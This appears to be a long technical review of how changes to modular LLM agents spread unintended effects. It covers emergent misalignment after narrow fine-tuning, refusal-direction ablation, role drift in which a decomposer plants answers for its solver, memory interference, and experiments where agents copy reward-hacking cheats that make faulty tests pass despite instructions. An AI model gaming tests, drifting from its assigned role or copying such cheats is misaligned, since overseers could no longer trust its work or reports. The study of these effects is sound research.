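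Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. Qwen3.8 may be resistant to the training, or it may have barely received it. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Qwen3.8, the adapter reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. They also trained each model only once per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's three inconsistent models suggest that a second run could have produced different results.

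The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models show more misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they do (a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. Both may be right, because the correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

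EMERGE also illustrates how easily a team could miss this spread. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

The shop's examples are correct decisions, so its fix is more like the controls in these experiments. Betley and colleagues found no comparable misalignment after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. In EMERGE, 12 of the 13 datasets had a control with the same prompts and harmless answers, and the controls barely shifted. This is good evidence that narrow training on sound examples does not usually make a model malicious. But it covers only misaligned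 behavior, and the shop's training could still change the length of replies or the content of the memory notes.

### Stopping early and training again

A team can limit the spread by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its control. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the progress and no early copy was both aligned and at least 90% trained. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

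Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough, because the model they followed kept getting better at its coding task after misalignment had begun to rise. The disagreement is partly about how much task performance a team will give up by stopping early. "Not significantly more misaligned" is also a weak standard, since a model that meets it could already have begun to shift slightly.

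Training on good data can hide the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Fine-tuning on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations worked much better, with a rate near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python prompt.

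In a decomposed agent, each module sends the model a different kind of prompt. A module whose prompts resemble the bad examples could therefore keep misbehaving even after every other module passes its tests.

### Behaviors that share representations

Shared weights make spread possible, but they don't explain why training on code should affect opinions about enslaving humans. One explanation is that the model already represented the two together before fine-tuning. At each layer, a model turns its input into activations, long lists of numbers, and researchers look for directions in them that go with a behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of persona-related directions that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that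 hadn't been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fine-tuning moved the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in partly the same directions.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured how far such representations overlap. They compared five categories of refusal with one another, such as refusing requests for violence or for copyrighted material. Separately, they compared five subjects on which a model might be sycophantic, or agree with a user's false claims. They did not compare refusal with sycophancy.

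For each request, they recorded the activations under a prompt that urged the model to comply and under one that urged it to refuse, and took the difference. The two directions in which these differences varied most form a plane that represents the category. Before fitting the planes used to measure overlap, they removed the two directions most closely tied to the final choice between refusing and complying, because that choice makes all the categories look alike. The overlap between two planes is then:

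overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂) / 2

θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other, and θ₂ is the angle between the directions that remain. Identical planes score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. In Gemma-2-9B, the overlap between refusal categories ranged from 0.06 to 0.69, and sycophancy about mathematics and about science overlapped by 0.84. Random planes overlap by less than 0.001.

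Sharma and colleagues then removed one category's plane from the activations, this time without first removing the decision directions. They measured the change in the refusal margin, the log probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". Over the last 12 layers, the average effect on other categories (4.73) was nearly as large as the effect on the category itself (5.03). Removing the "against policy" plane lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, which divides the odds of refusal by about 820. Removing the "harmful" plane lowered the margin for policy violations by only 0.21, which divides the odds by 1.2. The effects differed this much even though the overlap between the two planes is the same in both directions (0.22).

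Their explanation is that a plane has wider effects when it lies at a smaller angle to the directions tied to the final decision. The results for Gemma at the layer with this example don't fit that well:

| Plane removed | Angle to the decision | Effect on its own category | Effects on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37.2° | +3.84 | +2.85 to +3.44 |
| Against policy | 49.0° | −8.17 | −6.71 to −8.73 |
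| Harmful | 57.2° | −0.47 | −0.21 to −0.34 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75.2° | −7.86 | −6.99 to −7.86 |
| Sexual content | 79.7° | +0.98 | +0.31 to +1.31 |

Overlap was a weak guide to the size of an effect, with a rank correlation of 0.24 across three models. The deceptive plane, for example, is nearly perpendicular to the decision but has some of the largest effects. The effect depends heavily on which plane the researchers removed and very little on which category they tested. The reason for this asymmetry may be that all five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying, so anything that changes this choice affects every category. Removing the "harmful" plane hardly affected even harmful requests, so it could not have done much elsewhere.

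If the shop trains its model to refuse fewer refunds, it should therefore check other refusals, such as those for discounts. The study did not measure tone, so it gives no reason to expect a change there. Its experiments edited activations temporarily and involved no training, so they identify a way the effects of training could spread without showing how often this happens.

### Role drift

Giving each module its own weights should block both of these routes, but a shared reward can still change what the modules do. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two question-answering systems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. Each trainable module had its own adapter, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

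In the first system, one module writes a search query, a fixed program retrieves passages, and a reader answers yes or no from them. To test whether the reader used the passages, the researchers swapped them for ones implying the opposite answer. For example, a reader asked whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state should answer no if the passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada. During training, the share of these questions on which the reader followed the swapped passages fell from 0.86 to 0.54, close to the 0.506 expected of a reader that ignores the passages. The trained reader's accuracy on ordinary questions rose.

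In the second, a decomposer splits a question into simpler sub-questions, and a much smaller model, the solver, answers them in order. The decomposer is given the source passages but is prompted not to write answers from them. One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer named Pecos County in the later sub-questions, when it should have asked where Imperial is and then referred to the answer as "#1". The solver therefore no longer had to find the county. The share of sub-questions with an answer planted in this way rose from 0.14 to 0.60, and accuracy rose from about 0.24 to 0.55.

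Cao and colleagues call this role drift, meaning that a module stops doing its assigned job while the whole system's score holds or rises. It is nearly the reverse of a self-defeating improvement, in which a module gets better at its own job but the system gets worse. Separate adapters did not preserve the division of labor because the reward did not depend on it. The solver had only 0.5 billion parameters, compared with the decomposer's 7 billion, so planting answers raised the reward immediately. Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver partly to strengthen this incentive.

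A team that measured only accuracy would have approved both systems. It would have discovered the problems later, when it updated the documents and the reader kept giving old answers, or when it tried to audit the solver's reasoning and found that the decomposer had done the reasoning instead.

The reader got worse, but the reason is less clear. Cao and colleagues conclude that it relied on facts memorized in its weights. But guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, and the trained reader's accuracy was only 0.447, presumably because its prompt allows it to say that the passages don't support an answer. Training may have taught it to guess more often and decline to answer less often. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the paper gives the trained reader's score on swapped passages as 0.54, 0.589 and 0.75 in different places, though all three are well below 0.86.

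### Anchoring a module to its role

To prevent role drift, Cao and colleagues compare a module's predictions under two prompts. The role prompt describes the module's job, and the neutral prompt leaves out the instructions that define the role. For a possible next token *v*, the role utility is:

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

A positive value means the role prompt makes the token more likely. Suppose a passage implies "no", but the model tends to answer "yes" from memory. Before training, using invented probabilities, the role prompt lowers "yes" from 50% to 20%, raises "no" from 30% to 60% and leaves "unclear" at 20%. The utilities are log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, log(0.6/0.3) = +0.69 and 0. Subtracting their average, −0.07, gives the centered utilities in the table.

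| Reader | Measure | "yes" | "no" | "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Neutral prompt | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| | Role prompt | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| | Centered utility | −0.84 | +0.77 | +0.07 |
| After role drift | Neutral prompt | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| | Role prompt | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| | Centered utility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After useful learning | Neutral prompt | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| | Role prompt | 6.7% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
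| | Centered utility | −0.84 | +0.77 | +0.07 |

The Role Anchor penalty is the average squared difference between the centered utilities now (ū) and before reinforcement learning (ū₀), taken over the *n* likeliest tokens and then over all positions in the text:

L = mean over positions of [ (1/n) Σ (ū(v) − ū₀(v))² ]

In the drifted reader, the role prompt no longer makes a difference, and the penalty is (0.84² + 0.77² + 0.07²) / 3 = 0.43. In the reader that learned something useful, the penalty is zero. Its uncentered utilities all fell by 0.41 because probabilities must add up to 100%, but centering removes that shift. Training then maximizes the reward minus λL, summed over the modules, where λ sets the anchor's strength.

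The penalty protects the effect of the role prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that the model still performs the role. Suppose training raised "yes" under the neutral prompt to 95%, with 3% for "no" and 2% for "unclear". If the role prompt kept its old effect, the penalty would be zero, but "yes" would still be at 83% under the role prompt, against the evidence. This didn't happen in the experiments, but a team using the method would still need to test the role separately.

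### What the anchor cost

These are the averages over three training runs:

| Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader system: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader follows swapped evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions with a planted answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The reader answers about 12 fewer of the 176 questions correctly. In a separate comparison of anchor strengths, a weak anchor (λ = 0.02) scored 0.41 and no anchor scored 0.34, so a weak anchor may not reduce the reader's accuracy.

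Adding the anchor removed most of the decomposer system's accuracy gain. Training with reward alone raised accuracy by 0.310, while training with the anchor raised it by 0.057. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain was lost, which is the average of the percentages from three runs, with a spread of 19 points. Calculating the loss from the average gains in the table gives 82%. In the comparison of anchor strengths, the system reached an accuracy of 0.35 with the same anchor, which would put the loss closer to two thirds.

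They interpret the lost gain as the part that came from breaking the role, though some of it may instead be ordinary learning that the anchor blocked. As evidence against that possibility, they show that unanchored training moved the weights in the "drift direction" and anchored training no longer did. But they defined that direction as the average of the unanchored updates, so those updates were bound to align with it. The rise in planted answers is stronger evidence that a large share of the lost gain came from breaking the role.

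The experiments cover only two question-answering systems and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models might drift less or learn subtler shortcuts. Role Anchor also needs access to a module's weights and token probabilities, so a team cannot use it on a model it can only call through a provider's service.

### Other systems trained on one reward

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares one adapter shared by all roles with one adapter per role, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. With a shared adapter on mathematics, the role that settled the final answer wrote short outputs and received more than its share of the training, so the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. Separate adapters learned faster, but where several copies of a role worked in parallel, the larger models' accuracy in mathematics peaked and then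 fell. Each setup had only one training run.

One of Zeng and colleagues' workflows may contain another case of role drift. An evaluator was supposed to judge whether a generator's answer was correct and send it back if not. After training with separate adapters, the 1.7-billion-parameter version solved 57.6% of mathematics problems, up from 28.7%. Its evaluator had mainly learned to return answers cut off by the length limit, and a fixed rule that did only this worked about as well. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a useful adaptation, and the untrained evaluator may have been no better at judging correctness. But the trained evaluator would not reliably catch answers that were finished but wrong.

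Modules trained together can also become hard to exchange. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), two agents trained jointly reached 96% accuracy, against 16% for agents trained separately and then combined. Swapping the jointly trained agents' weights reduced accuracy to 6%. The swap gave each agent the other's job, so the drop shows that the agents had specialized, but not how well either would work with a new partner.

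A reward designed around the roles may avoid some of these problems. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) trains an agent to solve a task, inspect its own attempt and correct it, with a reward that links the roles. All three abilities improved together. The untrained inspector asked for a revision 98.3% of the time, which made it nearly useless as a check. Training reduced this to 60.4%, while the system's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 64.0%.

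## When does a change stay local?

Some of the edits described so far stayed local or nearly local. An unrelated recipe module barely changed an agent's job scores, and a long instruction file did not stop Claude Code from following one of its rules. The best evidence for locality comes from an agent in which ordinary code does much of the work, so one can trace which modules use which outputs.

### Breaking one layer at a time

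In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. They divided the code around its model into layers. One layer matches the customer's words to menu items ("ontology resolution"), and another rejects off-topic requests. They wrote 238 test cases in 23 slices, nearly all of which check a single layer. These checks call no language model, so they give the same result every time. The working agent passes all of them.

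The researchers then disabled seven layers one at a time and reran the tests. The case counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Fault | Change in total score (points) | Change in the layer's own slice (points) | Failures in own slice | Failures elsewhere | Slices that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic gate never rejects | −1.7 | −36 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Security scan allows everything | −5.0 | −63 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
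| Agent never escalates a request | −4.6 | −50 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Rewriter leaves messages unchanged | −5.9 | −80 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Splitter finds no sub-goals | −5.9 | −91 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Intent detector returns nothing | −4.2 | −25 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Menu lookup finds nothing | −26.5 | −95 | 20 | 43 | 9 |

Apart from the menu lookup, the faults caused most of their failures in the slice for the broken layer (51 of 65). Zhang and colleagues call such faults local. They call the menu lookup foundational because many other layers depend on its result. For example, the agent can't check a dish for allergens if it doesn't know which dish the customer means, and all six cases in the allergen slice failed.

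The intent detector is harder to classify. The table lists it among the local faults, but the text describes it as foundational. It caused as many failures in the common-questions slice, where five of six cases failed, as in its own slice of 20.

How far a fault spreads therefore depends on which modules use the broken module's output, directly or through others. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give this a mathematical form for systems in which effects are linear. They multiply the effects along each path from one module to another, then add up the paths:

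total effect of module *k* on module *j* = Σ over paths ( Π of the effects along the path )

A change to one module can't affect another if no path connects them. When there are several paths, the change can grow, shrink or cancel out along the way. For example, if one path passes on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of a change and another passes on −0.2, the downstream module doesn't change. This kind of analysis is hard to apply to two prompt modules in a shared context window, because both have a path to everything the model writes.

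The total score was a poor guide to any of the local faults. Zhang and colleagues call this masking and present it as something they discovered, but it follows from the size of the slices. The off-topic slice has 11 of the 238 cases, so even if all of them failed, the total would fall by only 4.6 points. They also worry that a team would take such a drop for noise. In these tests there is no noise, and a drop of four cases means that exactly four more cases failed. The worry is reasonable for tests that call a model, where scores vary from run to run. (The paper's conclusion gives the drops as 3 to 8 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

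The researchers repeated the experiment for a second business that uses the agent, with a Starbucks menu from Singapore. Breaking each of the seven layers lowered its own slice by 50 to 100 points, and only breaking the menu lookup affected another slice. But this suite has just 16 cases, and the researchers had checked beforehand that each would fail under its matching fault, so the large drops were guaranteed. The suite may also miss some spillover, because its cases cover only the seven layers that the researchers broke. On the first menu, the only other slice that breaking the intent detector damaged was the one for common questions, and the second suite has no such slice.

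### What a broken layer can tell us about a fix

This is good evidence that code can keep a fault from spreading, but it is weaker evidence about behavioral fixes because the tests stop before the model reads anything. In the real agent, much of these layers' output enters the model's context window, where a wrong menu item could affect the tone of the reply or the model's next tool call. The tests also had no cases for tool routing, memory, personalization or reflection, which are among the modules where other experiments found the most trouble. Zhang and colleagues rightly report these four slices as uncovered rather than passing.

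They also chose the faults themselves, and disabling a layer differs from improving it. A disabled layer returns nothing or lets everything through, whereas a fix usually makes a layer return a new, valid-looking value that later layers may never have handled. The experiment could therefore overstate the harm a typical edit does and miss the kind of harm a good edit might do.

The paper describes one set of real fixes, which went badly. The agent had occasionally placed orders that the customer had not confirmed, so its developers tightened the confirmation gate. For a period afterwards, the agent placed no order in about half of the rounds, even when the customer explicitly confirmed. A model's scores for live conversations barely changed, and people found the problem only by reviewing the conversations exhaustively. The routing slice should have revealed the problem, but it was empty.

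The researchers also reverted two other real fixes. One restored a fault that made the off-topic gate reject questions about what the agent could do. The other restored a fault that stopped the agent from working out which earlier suggestion a customer was choosing. Neither fault changed the score on any slice, because no test covered either behavior. Unchanged scores on other slices in the main table can likewise mean either that a fault did no harm there or that no test covered the behavior it harmed.

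An experiment can also show spillover that didn't happen. In an early version of this one, the researchers ran all the tests repeatedly in one running copy of the agent. An order placed by one test remained on the next pass and made the tests that list orders fail. Scores on the same slices therefore dropped whichever layer was broken, as they would if every layer fed a shared module. The researchers found the mistake by running the tests twice with no layer broken, a version of the null test that Kaplan recommends. Starting a fresh copy for each pass removed the effect.

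### A bound on changes to memory

Memory was one of the empty slices, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some memory changes to stay local. An agent that works for months has to compress its notes, and each compression changes what it might later read. In *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, Inhar (2026) defines interference as the expected difference between the agent's behavior before and after such an update. Inhar argues that interference depends on how often the agent retrieves the changed content, so memory should be divided into modules so that most requests never retrieve from the updated one.

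The argument can be written as a short calculation. Suppose the agent retrieves the updated store on a share *p* of requests. On all other requests the model reads exactly the same text as before, so its distribution of outputs is the same and the change is zero. On the requests that do use the store, suppose the probability of any given action changes by at most *D*. Then:

expected change = p × (average change when retrieved) + (1 − p) × 0 ≤ pD

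Suppose the shop keeps its payment notes in a separate data store, which the agent retrieves on 5% of requests. The team compresses these notes, and on those requests the probability of issuing a refund changes by at most 0.4. The average change over all requests is at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the expected number of refunds in 10,000 requests changes by at most 200. If all the notes were in one file that the agent loaded every time, *p* would be 1 and the limit would be 4,000.

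A change that is small on average can still be large for a few customers. In this example, the 500 requests that use payment notes could all face the full change of 0.4. *When Memories Collide* reports that interference in agent memory is concentrated in a minority of items. *D* is also harder to estimate than *p*, which a team can read from its logs. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) splits the risk from a memory into the same two factors. It points out that frequent retrieval measures exposure, not harm, since a note may be retrieved often because it is useful.

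Some evidence for the zero in the formula comes from a different kind of memory, a lookup table inside a model. *EngramEdit* (2026) made 2,000 edits to facts in such a table. Switching off a random set of updates unrelated to the fact being tested changed the average margin by 0.0003, and every prompt that had succeeded before still succeeded.

### When the agent starts retrieving different notes

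The bound assumes stable routing, meaning the update doesn't change which stores the agent retrieves for a request. This is a strong assumption because an agent usually has room for only a few notes and picks those that best match the request, so rewriting one note can push out another.

Suppose the compressed payment note is vaguer than the originals and matches all sorts of requests. On 25% of requests it now takes the place of a note about delivery or products. These requests were outside the original 5%, and the agent's behavior on them can change too. If *q* is the share of requests on which the selection changes, *D′* is the largest change on those, and *p* covers only requests where the selection stays the same, the bound becomes:

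expected change ≤ pD + qD′

With *D′* at 0.6, this gives 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.17, more than eight times the original limit. All the delivery notes are still in memory word for word, and the team would find nothing wrong by reading them.

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) studied an agent that used a model with fixed weights and saved lessons from each task it attempted. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, the agent first practiced a mixture of tasks, such as opening doors and picking things up, then practiced finding objects. When it stored each lesson separately, its success on the first set of tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5% after the second round of practice. The old lessons were still stored, but the second round had added many near-identical lessons about searching, and the agent often retrieved these instead.

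The size of the drop is uncertain because it is only about two standard errors and is the largest in twelve such comparisons, each based on two runs. With other designs on the same tasks, success didn't change when the agent stored all the lessons from an episode together, and it rose by 3 points when the agent searched its memory again every four steps. The design with the worst forgetting had also gained the most from old lessons when learning the new task (15 points). To reuse lessons across tasks, the agent must retrieve them outside the task they came from, which is the overlap that Inhar wants to minimize.

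A system can keep routing stable by retrieving records by an exact key, such as an order number. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that explicit records of this kind avoid interference between entries, whereas searching by similarity confuses related facts, such as one about Paris and another about Lyon. If the shop stored refund preferences under customers' account numbers, rewriting one customer's record would not change which record it retrieves for another. But this works only when the request supplies the key, which a request for "something like what I bought last winter" does not.

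### Do separate contexts contain mistakes?

Separate agents provide more isolation than separate stores, because an agent usually discards its whole context window when its work is done. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a system as a tree in which agents at the bottom gather findings and pass summaries up to a root agent that writes the answer. Only the root's context lasts for the whole task. An error in another agent's context disappears when that agent finishes, unless the error gets into the summary.

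Suppose a fraction *ε* of the items that enter the root's context are wrong. If there are *N* findings and *k* levels of agents, the root reads N^(1/k) items, and the chance that it reads nothing wrong is:

P(no errors in the root) = (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

If an agent has a 2% chance of error on each item it reads, a single agent reading 100 findings has a 13% chance of making no errors. With two levels, the root reads only ten summaries, and its chance of making no errors rises to 82%.

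This advantage assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than one finding, which He doesn't test. If a summary were wrong whenever any of its ten findings was, 18% of summaries would be wrong and the root's chance would fall back to 13%. Separate contexts would then do nothing to stop errors from spreading. The actual error rate is probably between these two cases, since an agent that summarizes may notice some errors and drop others by accident. Another reason He doubts this part of the model is that it treats a single wrong item as ruining the whole task.

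He measured the loss from separation more directly. In 550 searches that returned a single result, an agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57.1% of the time. He uses this figure to estimate the share of findings that survive each summary. From 1,012 records of multi-agent systems, He also estimates that about one in sixteen instructions between agents leads to work that misses the point. Together, these figures imply that each added level loses about 46% of the findings. That is probably too high, because it counts results the agent had no use for as lost, and because the first figure comes from an agent reading search results rather than summarizing for another agent.

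He studied findings and errors rather than fixes, but a lossy summary should affect fixes too. A boundary that blocks a fix's unwanted effects can also block its intended ones. For example, if the shop improves its refund agent to notice signs of fraud, the improvement is useless whenever the summary leaves those signs out.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents with separate contexts often share files so they can build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether bad behavior can spread this way. Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they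 couldn't complete. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task but could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted, usually labeled as accepted or rejected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. The rate rose to 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, and was 4% among agents whose record contained only honest work. No one had edited the agents' instructions or retrained the model.

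Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, a second model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code remained in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code would stop the spread.

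Agents may copy cheats because they treat an earlier cheat's acceptance as permission, or because they find in the record a working method for a test that honest code cannot pass. The labels clearly matter, which supports the first explanation, but so many agents copied rejected cheats that the second probably matters too. Agents would have less reason to copy in ordinary work, where honest solutions can succeed.

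One result resembles the side effects of prompt edits. The team's instructions included a sentence stating that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't see the sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, but they also differed in whether they belonged to a team, so the sentence may not account for the whole gap.

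Cheating did not always spread between agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so whether cheating spreads can depend more on the model reading a shared file than on the file itself.

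Starting with a fresh context also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be chance. This fits He's claim that much of what goes wrong in a short-lived context ends when that context does.

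The same thing may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested, and undesired behavior that seems to have spread through the swarm. It cautions that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the behavior spread less than it appears to have, because some of the agents on the board were already inclined to cheat.

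### What each kind of boundary lets through

Developers can separate modules in several ways, and each blocks something different.

| Boundary | What it blocks | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Code interface | Changes inside a module that leave its outputs the same | Different outputs, including text that a model will read |
| Typed output (fixed fields, such as a yes or no and an amount) | Tone, emphasis and stray instructions in prose | A wrong value in a valid field |
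| Separate model calls | One call's instructions reaching another | Whatever the upstream call writes, and the effects of training a shared model |
| Separate agents | The details of another agent's work | Summaries, messages and shared files |
| Restricted attention between prompt sections | One section changing how the model represents another | The effect of both sections on the answer, if the answer can attend to both |

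Restricting attention between prompts may not keep a change local. The shop could prevent the tokens of its refund policy from attending to those of its tone prompt, so that the tone prompt doesn't affect how the model represents the policy. But if the model attends to both prompts when it decides on the refund, the tone instruction "Do everything you can to leave the customer happy" can still change the decision. To prevent that, the shop would have to hide the tone prompt until the model has decided, which amounts to making a separate call.

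Typed outputs work best with separate calls. The shop could make one call that reads the refund policy, the order and the customer's message, and returns only a decision, an amount and a reason chosen from a list. Ordinary code would reject any refund after 30 days. A second call would read the tone prompt and the decision, and write the reply. Distributed Feature Composition kept telephone features apart in much the same way.

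With this design, the edit to the tone prompt could not have caused the late refund for the shoes, because the call that decides on refunds never reads that prompt and the code enforces the 30-day limit. But the friendlier reply could still promise a refund that the system had refused. If the customer then writes back that the shop has agreed to pay, that message goes to the call that decides on refunds, so the tone prompt can indirectly affect the decision. The code would still enforce the 30-day limit, but it would not protect a rule that requires judgment about, for example, whether a customer has opened the cosmetics.

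## How can a team tell whether a fix has spread?

To find out whether a new tone prompt has made a shop's agent more lenient about refunds, the team has to run the agent with and without the edit and compare its decisions, since reading the prompt won't show this. The comparison can take thousands of runs because agents vary from run to run and the harm from one edit is often small.

### Testing one edit

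Suppose the shop wants to add "Do everything you can to leave the customer happy" to its tone prompt. Before making the edit, the team writes down the target (fewer curt replies) and the behaviors that must not change, such as refund decisions, tool choices and memory notes. It sets a tolerance for each behavior, ideally the smallest change that would alter the decision to release the edit. Kaplan also fixes these limits in advance. The list should include some behaviors that seem unrelated to the edit, because nobody will think to check those later.

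The team then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. The customer's message, order records, stored memories, tools, model version and grader must all match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the pairing in one planned experiment as invalid because one version received an altered copy of the code, even though the task names were the same.

Each version needs several runs. In another example from the same book, one setup led another by 0.054 across five tasks because it was 0.300 ahead on a single task. After three runs of each setup, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero. The book recommends at least three runs.

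The team compares the results slice by slice, since a total can hide a large drop in one slice. Suppose the refund slice has 300 cases, and in one run of each version the old prompt gets 240 right and the new one 230. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two versions disagree. If the edit broke 15 cases and repaired 5, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With a test that ignored the pairing, the probability of so large a gap would be 32%, and the team would probably dismiss it. With several runs per version, the team should average each case's scores first, because repeated runs of the same case don't count as independent cases.

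To confirm the cause, the team removes only the new line and runs the slice again. If the score recovers, the line was probably responsible. If it doesn't, something else may have changed, such as the provider's model. Anthropic's engineers traced Claude Code's drop in quality to the length limit by removing lines this way.

Finally, the team releases the edit to a small, random share of customers, because some harms are too rare to show up in a test set. If the edit causes one improper refund per thousand requests, the team needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The team also needs a plan for undoing the edit's effects, because restoring the old prompt does not delete the memory notes that the new version wrote or recover the money it refunded.

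### How many tasks the comparison needs

An agent's results vary between runs even when nobody changes the agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repairs. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and setting it to zero did not remove the variation.

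Suppose an edit lowers success from 80% to 77%, and the team wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If each version runs on its own *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √( [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / n ) = √(0.337 / n)

The measured difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.03 = 2.80 × SE and solving for *n* gives:

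n = 2.80² × 0.337 / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 tasks per version

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take only about 290. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a formula for regression testing that uses 1.64 instead of 1.96 because it tests only for falls, which lowers the 2,900 to about 2,300. A team that also wants to detect unplanned improvements needs the 2,900.

Running both versions on the same tasks lowers the requirement. If the edit breaks a share *b* of the tasks and repairs a share *c*, the number of tasks is:

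n = 2.80² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

All three rows below describe the same fall of three points.

| Tasks broken | Tasks repaired | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |
| 7.5% | 4.5% | 1,040 |
| 3.0% | 0% | 250 |

The first row applies if success under one version doesn't help predict success under the other, so pairing gains nothing. The last row applies only if the agent never varies by chance. The middle row is more realistic. One of the steadier agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had scores with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If its results varied independently from task to task, two runs of the unchanged agent would disagree on about 12% of tasks (2 × 500 × 0.011²).

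Repeating each task reduces the number of different tasks a team needs, but not the total number of task runs. If the edit affects all tasks about equally, running about 350 tasks three times each is roughly as good as running 1,040 tasks once. To show that a fix stayed local, the team must rule out a fall larger than its tolerance. If the tolerance is three points and the true change is zero, this takes about as many tasks as detecting a three-point fall.

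With a more precise score, a team can need fewer runs. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) checked what an agent did along the way, such as whether it left error messages visible when verifying its work. These checks were 13 to 57 times less noisy than the final pass-or-fail result. The researchers warn that an agent can pass more of these checks without solving more tasks, but a team looking for spillover often wants to know whether the behavior itself changed.

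### Checking twenty slices at once

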